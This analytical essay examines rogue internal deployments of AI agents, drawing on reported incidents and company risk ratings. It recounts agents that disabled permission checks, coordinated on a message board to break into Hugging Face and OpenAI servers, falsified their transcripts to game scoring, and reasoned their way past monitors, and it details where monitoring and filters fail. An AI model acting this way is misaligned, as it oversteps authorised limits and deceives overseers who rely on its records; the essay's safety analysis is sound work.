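METR also collected incidents from published reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but it varied in quality and could fail.

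METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR did not claim that any agent had started one. Its evidence about motive is much more consistent with an agent that starts an extra copy of itself to finish a task than with one that wants to take over the company.

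Both limits apply to a company that is already trying to find or stop the deployment. They are much less reassuring if the company has noticed nothing, and several of the year's incidents went unnoticed for weeks or months.

The evidence for these limits is also getting old. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". If the length of tasks that models can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it grew to between four and five times its previous level from the end of March to early December. METR found that agents were weak at stealth, so that may have improved more slowly, but nobody outside the companies seems to have measured it as thoroughly since.

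METR considers regular assessments of whole companies much more promising than assessments of single models. But by early December, it did not appear to have published a second round covering the four companies. Its later study with extensive access, the November assessment, covered only Anthropic and dealt with how much AI was speeding up research there.

### Unmonitored agents on a sensitive cluster

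Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August risk report discloses the closest known case to a rogue internal deployment. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's logging and automated review did not cover this employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and nobody was monitoring those agents either. One of them deleted many jobs, according to ai.rud.is.

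Anthropic found out through the deletions. Mowshowitz and ai.rud.is describe no harm other than the lost jobs, and neither reports how long the agents had been running. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted others by mistake, but has no record of the agent's work to check this against.

The extra agents fit the definition of a rogue internal deployment, because they were running on the company's cluster without the monitoring and permission checks that should have restrained them. They fit less well with METR's description of agents running "without human knowledge or permission", because the employee had asked for the work and presumably knew that agents were doing it, even if nobody had thought about what those agents were allowed to do. Shlegeris included careless employees among the people who could start a rogue deployment, and this was a small, accidental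 example.

An exemption from logging and some old instructions were enough to put unrestricted agents on a sensitive cluster without a break-in. A company that prepared only for deliberate attempts would have missed this incident. The deployment was small, but it was harmful because the agents had wide permissions.

The most worrying part is that Anthropic discovered the agents through missing jobs. An agent that had read sensitive files or slightly changed an experiment would not have left that sign, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how many there have been. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but Mowshowitz quotes its admission that automated review "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on its most sensitive clusters.

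### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI incident in July involved far more agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt based on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

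The agents organised themselves quickly, with more than 50 joining within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from control of one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

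Agents also attacked OpenAI itself, which is more relevant to rogue internal deployment. On 19 July they gained full administrator access to a cluster that supported the company's virtual machines for research. During the clean-up, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and shut down six groups of programs that models had started.

This incident resembled a rogue internal deployment but was not quite one. OpenAI had launched the agents in a system it had designed, and could stop them by ending the evaluation. According to OpenAI, the agents gained access, credentials and accounts, rather than new copies of the model running on their own. The incident belongs in Greenblatt's broader group of violated security invariants, because the agents broke through the barriers that separated them from the internet and from each other. Administrator access to one cluster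 does not necessarily include access to the weights, but an AI trying to run a hidden copy would have to make much the same kind of progress.

Compute accounting would probably not have caught the agents, because they were working inside an approved job, as in Shlegeris's case. Their unauthorised project was much larger, though, with hundreds of agents pooling their work.

#### How long it went unnoticed

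The agents were not especially stealthy. They wrote tens of thousands of readable messages, and in early July their activity crashed the service they were using to communicate. An agent left the first message during training on 12 May, but the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came 68 days later, on 19 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in three days earlier, without knowing who was responsible.

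After the earlier alert on 27 June, responders traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Detection had worked reasonably well, and the failure was in interpreting the evidence.

METR's two limits mostly held. About 1,200 agents could operate for days while nobody was looking for them, but OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face attack within about a day of starting to investigate. It then stopped the evaluations, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model that did most of the hacking.

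However, the shutdown was less complete than OpenAI first thought. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using that family of research models was off and that the models' weights were locked down. Six days later, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic. Nothing suggests that this version was hiding, yet it went unnoticed for six days during a company-wide response. A copy that was trying to stay hidden might last longer.

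On 19 July, agents running on a different model also found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. So a misaligned AI might not need to keep a copy running if it could leave something useful for a later agent to find. Responders would then have to search the company's files as well as end every suspicious job.

#### What the agents were trying to do

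The agents were trying to pass their test. According to OpenAI, ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the experts who built ExploitGym had speculated that a few of its tasks might be impossible.

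Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They thought the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Some of the agents' behaviour along the way looks much more like what control researchers worry about. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the other agents. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but did it anyway.

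Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all small in scale. The entries were meant to fool the scoring program, not OpenAI's security staff, but the company's monitors rely on the same kind of record. A model that learns to falsify its transcript to get a better score could later use that skill to deceive a monitor.

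Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed their environment and communicated without permission more and more often, and that training had rewarded some of the probing. The company had also trained the model to be unusually persistent. If training rewards both persistence and cheating, agents may try to get around restrictions even if they have no long-term aim.

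The three independent investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their investigation also did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which included the events most like a rogue internal deployment. For those events, the public depends on OpenAI's account and CrowdStrike's check of it.

### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations, and by the second day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Claude had been working on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company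 that built the exercises.

In each incident Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

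These incidents were not rogue internal deployments. Anthropic had started every run, the runs took place on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems, and only outsiders were harmed. Each attack involved only one copy of Claude. The incidents are useful mainly as evidence about how well a company can find misconduct in its own records and why models misbehave.

In its first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these runs in August while gathering material for METR. They contained the fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. That discovery led to the search of 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic says found nothing else as serious.

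The earliest of the first three incidents went unnoticed for about three months and the fourth for about seven. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the incidents either. Rep. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would have caught the first three, which seems fair given what prompted the search. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's automated review sampled just 0.2% of the category of traffic in which the incidents occurred.

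#### When a model's reasoning misleads the monitor

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic later revised this view, concluding that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote.

To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets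 evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

It also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but those that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm. This is a real example of a shared blind spot, since a monitor that accepts the model's explanation may accept every later action that depends on it.

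In a simulated exercise based on these incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better, but were still willing to do so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation. It found no coordination between agents, no attempts to conceal evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents.

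### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, observed similar behaviour in late July. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs (about 8%), according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project.

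This was not a rogue internal deployment either, since AISI was running the models. It had also deliberately given them internet access and switched off their safety classifiers. But models from two different companies exceeded their instructions in the same test, which makes it harder to blame the July incidents on one company's training mistakes. AISI warned that agents working in "an internal research or privileged-access setting" could cause harm by going beyond their authorised scope.

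Another OpenAI case became public only in September. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), an article on the technology blog Techdirt, describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. From 26 May, some of them impersonated one of its administrators. OpenAI had apparently known about this for many months before disclosing it. The agents were coordinating on someone else's website, so this too falls short of a rogue internal deployment, but it shows that the public record depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. All of the year's well-known incidents involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but this is not evidence that agents at Google and Meta behaved better.

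### Cheating and going rogue

Many people described the summer's incidents as AI "going rogue". METR's president testified in September at a US Senate subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Others objected to the word. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American "It's not gone rogue" and said the OpenAI agents had cheated to complete a task they had been given.

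Woodward is right about the motive, as far as anyone can tell. There is no good evidence that a model in any of these incidents wanted power for its own sake or was working against its developer over the long term. That is some evidence against the view that current models are already plotting.

But a deployment can be rogue whatever the model's motive. The OpenAI agents collected credentials, created administrator accounts and falsified records just to do well on a test. The same steps would also help a model with worse aims. Preventing rogue deployments is therefore worthwhile even if no current model is scheming. In the near future, the most likely source of a rogue deployment may be an agent trying to complete its task.

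Such an agent should be easier to catch than a schemer, and it may stop when its task ends. Activity on the OpenAI message board fell sharply late on 13 July, after many of the agents' runs had finished. A schemer would have more reason to avoid crashing a shared service and to stay quiet until it had what it needed. The incidents are therefore good evidence that current models can get past technical barriers, but weak evidence about how long those models could stay hidden.

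Agents may also misbehave less often than these cases suggest. In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI evaluations, people had told the models to hack something and had removed some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The agents that deleted jobs on Anthropic's sensitive cluster are an important exception, because they were doing ordinary work for an employee.

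### How Anthropic's risk rating rose

Anthropic has published four estimates of the overall risk from misaligned models since October 2025. It considers several routes to catastrophe, including persistent rogue internal deployment.

| Published | Main models | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
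| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Models in use up to mid-July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) bases the first estimate on a judgment that Opus 4 was neither very capable nor very devious. The model often failed at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

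METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the overall rating and agreed that persistent rogue internal deployment contributed little to the risk. METR's main doubt was whether Opus 4 would have to write down a misaligned goal to act on it, especially if training had put pressure on its written reasoning.

The argument that the models were not capable enough soon weakened. In February, Anthropic still rated the risk from Opus 4.6 about the same as it had rated the risk from Opus 4. In April, it warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low. By August, its case depended heavily on the narrower claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

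Anthropic's August report also contained evidence that weakens this argument. The company had accidentally let the model's written reasoning affect the scores of some training episodes, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates that this affected 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. METR had raised this type of problem nine months earlier.

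Even so, Anthropic's formal argument in August still supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. ai.rud.is attributes the change mainly to the AISI test, whose transcripts Anthropic had not yet seen. According to The Next Web, that test took place after 15 July, the end of the period the report covers. The higher rating therefore reflects Anthropic's doubts about its own assessment more than any specific discovery about rogue deployments.

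Ratings like these can show a trend but not how steep it is. The risk could have doubled or risen tenfold between "very low" and "low". The scope also changed, since the pilot concentrated on one model and the August report covered several.

Outside review of the latest rating was less extensive than for the first. In 2025, METR saw unredacted drafts, requested further evidence and interviewed key employees. Its review of the August rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

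A review of this kind can find weak arguments but not incidents that the company has missed. For example, Anthropic did not yet know about the January break-in in mid-August, so nobody could have learned of it by reading the risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of METR's future reviews to be different, now that Anthropic has announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

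## Whether control works better here than against other threats

Besides starting an unauthorised copy of itself, a misaligned model might sabotage safety research, plant flaws in code or corrupt the training data for its successor. Control measures that work well against one of these threats may do little against another. A rogue internal deployment should be easier to control than the other threats because it breaks an unusually clear rule, but the fact that it can begin in a few quick steps during ordinary work makes it harder.

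### A rule that software can check

The rule requires the company to know about and monitor every running copy of the model. A program on an accelerator either complies or doesn't, and someone with good records can find out which. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt calls such security invariants "well-defined".

Research has no comparable rule. Suppose an agent tests whether a new training method makes models more honest, and reports that it doesn't. The method may be useless, or the agent may have made a mistake or spoiled the test on purpose. Even a reviewer who reads the whole transcript might not be able to tell which. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". Anthropic's April assessment gives examples such as writing buggy code, running needlessly slow experiments and spending time on unpromising ideas, all of which honest researchers do too.

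A company could look for sandbagging in an agent's overall failure rate, but it would need a lot of data. If 20% of an honest agent's experiments fail and 25% of a sandbagging agent's do, the company would need about 420 experiments to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That assumes it knows the honest failure rate exactly, which it won't for a new model working on new problems. Even then, it wouldn't know which failures were deliberate. The company can establish that there is a rogue deployment by finding just one program running the model where none should be.

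The rule applies whatever the agent's motive, so a company that enforced it would stop careless agents as well as scheming ones. When an agent on Anthropic's sensitive cluster started others with their permission checks turned off, it was clear that the safeguards had failed, even without knowing why the agent did it. Motive matters much more in Anthropic's risk assessments. The April one leaves out "honest mistakes", and Mowshowitz relays a point from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that, under the August report's definition of misalignment, an AI that carelessly starts a crowd of helper agents could do harm without being misaligned.

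A clear rule also makes it easier to search old records for violations. The transcript search in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) began by looking for public IP addresses and web addresses, which internet access tends to leave behind. A company could similarly search for signs of unapproved programs loading the weights, but half-hearted research leaves no traces that specific.

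The company can also test its defences fairly cleanly. If staff secretly started 100 harmless unauthorised copies of the model and the security team found every one, the company could be 95% confident of missing fewer than 3% of copies like those. The result wouldn't cover methods the staff hadn't thought of, which is a serious limitation if the model is better at hacking than they are. Companies can also test reviewers by planting deliberate errors in research, but there are far more ways to do research slightly badly than to start an unauthorised copy.

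One detection may be enough to make a company act. Anthropic wrote in February that "just a handful of unambiguous detected sabotage attempts" could lead it to remove a model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. An unauthorised copy of a model is far more likely to count as unambiguous sabotage than a failed experiment is.

### When the rule has exceptions

These advantages shrink if the company breaks its own rule. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents and, for innocent reasons, doesn't monitor 5% of them. A rogue copy would then be one of 5,001 unmonitored agents, so the lack of monitoring would no longer distinguish it. Anthropic's deleted jobs came from this sort of exception, since the employee's use of AI was already outside the logging system. So a company has to remove most of its authorised exceptions before an unauthorised one will stand out.

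Clear violations can also go unrecognised. Anthropic took seven months to find its earliest break-in, even though it was a discrete event that left a clear trace in the transcript. At OpenAI, responders saw agents using a message board they weren't supposed to have and let the run continue.

Mowshowitz raises a related doubt about whether a single detection would prompt a serious response. Companies already find and tolerate a fair amount of misbehaviour in their models, so the dangerous kind would have to look different from what staff see every week. This is a good objection to relying on transcripts, where an agent getting round an obstacle to finish its task may look much like an agent starting on something worse. It has less force against a rule about running programs, if the company treats every breach as serious. But a company that found ten unauthorised copies a week, all made through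 carelessness, would soon be tempted to stop treating each one as serious.

### Concentrated and diffuse failures

Greenblatt treats rogue deployments differently from sabotage mainly because the two require different amounts of misbehaviour. In a concentrated failure, an AI can do serious damage with a few actions or in a short time, possibly within a single run of one agent. In a diffuse failure, the AI has to behave differently from a well-aligned model in many actions, each of which does little harm. Greenblatt classes most violations of security invariants as concentrated and most sabotage and manipulation as diffuse.

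To stop a concentrated failure, reviewers sometimes have to block a suspicious action until someone has checked it, and they have to be quick because important projects wait while they decide. For diffuse failures, Greenblatt thinks it could be acceptable to let the agent continue and to review its work much later, because usually nothing very bad can happen quickly.

Concentrated failures also require reviewers to find the few actions that matter. Suppose a company can afford to examine 1% of its agents' actions closely, and its reviewers recognise 30% of the harmful ones they read. If they choose actions at random, they will almost certainly catch at least one of 2,000 acts of sabotage, but they have only a 1.5% chance of catching any of the five steps that start a rogue copy. If a filter chooses the 1% instead, and passes on 90% of such steps, their chance of catching the launch rises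 to 79%. (All these figures assume independent misses, so a shared blind spot would lower them.)

Filtering alarms matters much more for rogue deployments than for sabotage. Anthropic's monitoring has a second stage that removes common false alarms before people read the rest. According to Mowshowitz, it reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine ones. That may be a reasonable trade against diffuse sabotage, because more evidence will come along, but the filter might discard the only warning the company would get of a rogue launch.

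The distinction between concentrated and diffuse failures is one of degree, as Greenblatt acknowledges, and countermeasures built for concentrated failures will often help with diffuse ones. A rogue deployment can belong to both groups, because starting a copy takes a few actions, while keeping it hidden and useful for weeks takes many. Anthropic's February report estimated how often a model would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe by each route. It put the frequency at "low" for stealing the weights, "moderate" for persistent rogue deployment and "high" for diffuse sandbagging. Rogue deployment may be in the middle because it belongs to both groups.

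The company therefore gets more chances to catch the rogue copy after the launch, but these come mostly from compute accounting and sensors on the machines, because the copy's transcripts don't reach the monitors.

### Few chances and little time

A rogue deployment can begin during routine work, so a company can't reserve its best reviewers for unusual tasks. Anthropic's staff use the unreleased Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If even a small part of that work involves access to the weights, opportunities to start a rogue deployment will be common.

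The model might also wait until it expects to succeed. In April, Anthropic found it plausible that Mythos Preview would sometimes fail if it tried to set up a rogue deployment, partly because most agents aren't told what monitoring is in place and are bad at guessing it. Each failure would be another chance to catch the model. Mowshowitz points out that people with one chance at something and a lot to lose often wait until they are very confident or about to lose the chance. A model capable enough to see the risks might do the same, and not act until long after it first could. Its developer would see no failed attempts in the meantime, and might take this as evidence that the model was safe.

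Diffuse sabotage leaves defenders more room for error than a rogue deployment does, because doing more damage usually means leaving more evidence. Anthropic argues that rare, mild sandbagging might escape notice but wouldn't matter much, while frequent, severe sandbagging would show up in the quality of Claude's research, which its researchers watch closely. Transcript monitors don't cover an unmonitored copy's work, so the copy could do more harm without giving them more evidence, though it would still have to avoid other safeguards.

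Sandbagging could still do substantial damage without being noticed. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to implement a specific experiment or safeguard correctly, at least in projects that were some employee's main priority. Even within that limit, a two-week safety experiment could take eight weeks. If the company deployed its next model after six, the result would come too late to affect that decision, and backups could not restore the lost time. Anthropic also expects people to become less likely to notice sandbagging as models become more reliable, presumably because they will check the models' work less.

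A company thus has many chances to notice diffuse sabotage, but it is unlikely to succeed at any one of them and may run out of time. There are few chances to catch a rogue launch, though a company that has built the right detector could be very likely to succeed at each one.

### High stakes without urgency

A failure can take only a few actions and have high stakes without needing to be blocked immediately. A reader made this argument in reply to Greenblatt's essay, using poisoned training data as the example.

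That reply weakens the general claim that concentrated failures are hard to control. If a company has six weeks before a poisoned dataset goes into training, it can review the dataset slowly, with several methods, and without interrupting any agent's work. The number of actions determines how many chances the company will have to catch the AI in the act, but whether it can safely wait to look until afterwards depends instead on how long the harm takes to become permanent.

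Rogue deployments are hard to control because they can take few actions and little time. If a copy can send the weights out of the cluster in half an hour, a review the next morning comes too late. But the company partly controls how much time it has. If the copy can't send out much data, reach the internet or alter other jobs, it will need longer to do anything permanent, and slower monitoring becomes more useful. The company therefore has a reason to spend money on internal barriers as well as on faster reviewers.

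### How Anthropic rated its safeguards

In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the factors that reduced the risk from each of six threats. In the table, "propensity" means the model's tendency to attempt the threatened action.

| Threat | Likely lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Moderate | Weak | Limited trust in the model's reliability: moderate. Training that rewards good work on similar tasks: weak |
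| Targeted undermining of safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Limited trust in the model's reliability: weak |
| Code backdoors to help later models | Moderate | Moderate | Other security infrastructure: moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Moderate | Weak | Better safeguards in future: weak |
| Self-exfiltration | Moderate | Weak | Limited stakes: moderate. Weight security and blocking: weak |
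| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Weak | Weak | Unlikely to use the copy harmfully: moderate. Compute-use monitoring: weak |

On these ratings, control looks less effective against rogue internal deployment than against targeted sabotage or code backdoors. The only factor that Anthropic rated above "weak" for rogue deployment was that Mythos Preview probably wouldn't use the copy for anything harmful. That is a judgment about the model's aims, so it doesn't help when those aims are bad, which is the case control is meant for.

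The ratings measure how much each factor adds to Anthropic's confidence that the threat poses no major risk, not how often monitoring catches each kind of misconduct. A monitor could therefore catch the same share of attempts at two threats and still deserve a different rating for each. For example, a monitor with an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts at sabotage, but would miss a single rogue launch 70% of the time.

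Anthropic's reasons follow this pattern. It thought catching even a small percentage of attempts at targeted undermining would probably be enough, because it would then search for similar attempts and could reverse most of the harm if it acted reasonably soon. But it warned that for rogue deployment, "even one successful launch could have serious consequences".

Monitoring is also rated "weak" against diffuse sandbagging, but for a different reason. A model may not need to write down any reasoning to do a task slightly badly, so its transcript may contain nothing to detect. For rogue deployment, Anthropic thought its monitors were somewhat likely to catch at least one attempt before a persistent copy went on to pursue another of the threats. Its main remaining worry was fast attacks, such as copying out the weights or interfering with the monitoring. Blocking such actions immediately could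 reduce that worry, but it wouldn't help a company recognise a mediocre experiment as sabotage.

The small number of actions doesn't explain the ratings well by itself. In its February report, Anthropic estimated that targeted sabotage of research would take fewer misaligned actions than a persistent rogue deployment, but it rated monitoring as moderate against the sabotage and weak against the deployment. If the number of chances to catch the AI mattered most, monitoring should have been rated weaker against the sabotage. The time available for repair seems to have mattered more, which fits the reader's reply to Greenblatt.

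The comparison is less clear for short rogue deployments. Anthropic counted these as targeted undermining, a category in which monitoring has a "moderate" rating. That rating depends largely on being able to reverse the damage, but a brief deployment could do something irreversible, so the table probably makes monitoring look more effective against short deployments than it was.

The ratings also depend on the model. Between February and April, Anthropic lowered its rating of monitoring from moderate to weak for both data poisoning and self-exfiltration, although it said its monitoring had improved in that time. Mythos Preview was considerably more capable than Opus 4.6, so better monitoring could still give less confidence.

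For the same reason, the table doesn't settle how well control could work with better measures. It describes one company's safeguards in one month, when much of its monitoring happened after the fact. If Anthropic had kept the same monitors but moved the weights to servers no agent could read from, monitoring might still have been "weak" while the overall risk of a rogue deployment fell a great deal.

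### The August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) groups threats more broadly than the April ratings did. It makes separate claims about reversible threats, diffuse sandbagging and irreversible threats, which include rogue internal deployment, and concludes in all three cases that catastrophic harm from internal use is "likely to be mitigated". That wording suggests control works about equally well against each, whereas in the April ratings control did less well against rogue deployment than against targeted sabotage.

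The supporting arguments vary more in strength. For reversible threats, Anthropic relies on catching at least one of several attempts. For sandbagging, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic argues that sandbagging alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that the company might catch it. For irreversible threats, Anthropic's reasoning about detection refers back to its claim that it has thought about the possible threats carefully enough. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is a good argument, and it seems to be the weakest of the three, because a company can foresee a threat and still respond too slowly.

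Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time, but thinks that models also do worse work when they lack motivation, which would be much harder to catch. He doubts that this effect is large enough to be a serious problem yet. If he is right, low motivation is a second innocent-looking explanation for poor research, which makes deliberate sabotage even harder to identify.

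The three claims cover only misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or that appears in particular circumstances. Control is harder when a model is misaligned across a wide range of situations and nobody has noticed. For that case, Anthropic says only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company relies more on its judgment that such a model is unlikely to exist than on its ability to limit the harm.

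Mowshowitz rejects even the weaker claim. He argues that if Anthropic had failed to notice misalignment that pervasive, it would probably have failed to mitigate it too. This is persuasive for safeguards that depend on spotting bad behaviour, but less so for access restrictions, which stop an agent from reading the weights even if nobody suspects it. The clear rule is most valuable in this case, because a company can enforce it without knowing anything about the model's goals.

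### Prevention and detection

Control probably works better against rogue internal deployment than against diffuse sabotage when a company can block unauthorised copies in advance. If its servers don't release the weights and reject any request that would bypass the monitors, an agent can't start an unauthorised copy by ordinary means, whether it is scheming, careless or following old instructions, and nobody has to interpret its behaviour. But a company has no way to stop diffuse sabotage such as an agent thinking a little less hard about a safety experiment.

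For agents whose work requires direct access to the weights, the company has to notice the launch of an unauthorised copy and stop it in time. Control is probably weaker here than against targeted sabotage or code backdoors, which leave behind something that people often have days or weeks to inspect. An unauthorised copy is easy to recognise, but this helps only if an automatic system can act within seconds or the copy can't do anything permanent before a person responds.

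The comparison therefore depends heavily on how many of a company's agents need that access. The company can reduce that number by redesigning its systems, though this would slow its research somewhat. It is much harder to see how a redesign would help it tell deliberately poor research from an honest failure.

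## Whether companies will do it, and what the law requires

A company that knows how to prevent rogue deployments might still not do it. It would have to pay for the measures, apply them to everyone and keep them running, and these institutional problems may be harder than the technical problem of building them.

### What companies gain and lose

Very few organisations have to act. METR's spring assessment covered four companies, and only a handful of others train models of similar ability. These companies own or rent most of the machines involved, so they can encrypt weights or change a scheduler's rules without a new law, a treaty or a rival's consent. They also get some of the benefit, because the same measures hinder spies and stop careless AI agents from deleting other people's work.

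But the measures slow research. A company whose software progress slowed by 6% would fall about three weeks behind an otherwise equal rival every year. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that the first company with transformative internal AI would gain compounding advantages, so companies have a strong incentive to move fast and accept greater security risks. Most people who would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe are not a company's shareholders or customers.

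Outsiders also can't see whether a company has taken these precautions. When a released model misbehaves, users complain and researchers test it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals. If two companies published the same description of their monitoring, but one monitored all its agents and the other only half, customers couldn't tell them apart. The more careful company would pay for the extra monitoring and get little commercial credit for it.

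Senior staff are another problem because they can often authorise exceptions. An executive who wants an experiment finished quickly might exempt it from logging, and a second approver is a weak safeguard if the executive can fire that person. Kwon and Casper mention personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their internal systems can do or how the company uses them. This might deter executives from lying about exemptions, but not from granting them.

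### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the company's internal use of its models, according to the Latham & Watkins client alert *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. It must also address the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", the statute's closest reference to rogue internal deployment.

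A company has to follow the framework it publishes, but Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for what goes in it. A company that monitored only half its agents would therefore be breaking the law only if it had promised to monitor more.

The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The statute lists a model evading its developer's control as one route to such harm. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, but the wording that Delaney and colleagues quote also allows "another reasonable schedule".

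The statute's duties concerning frameworks, risk summaries and incidents apply to internal use of models as well as to released models. Its public transparency reports are required only for released models, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

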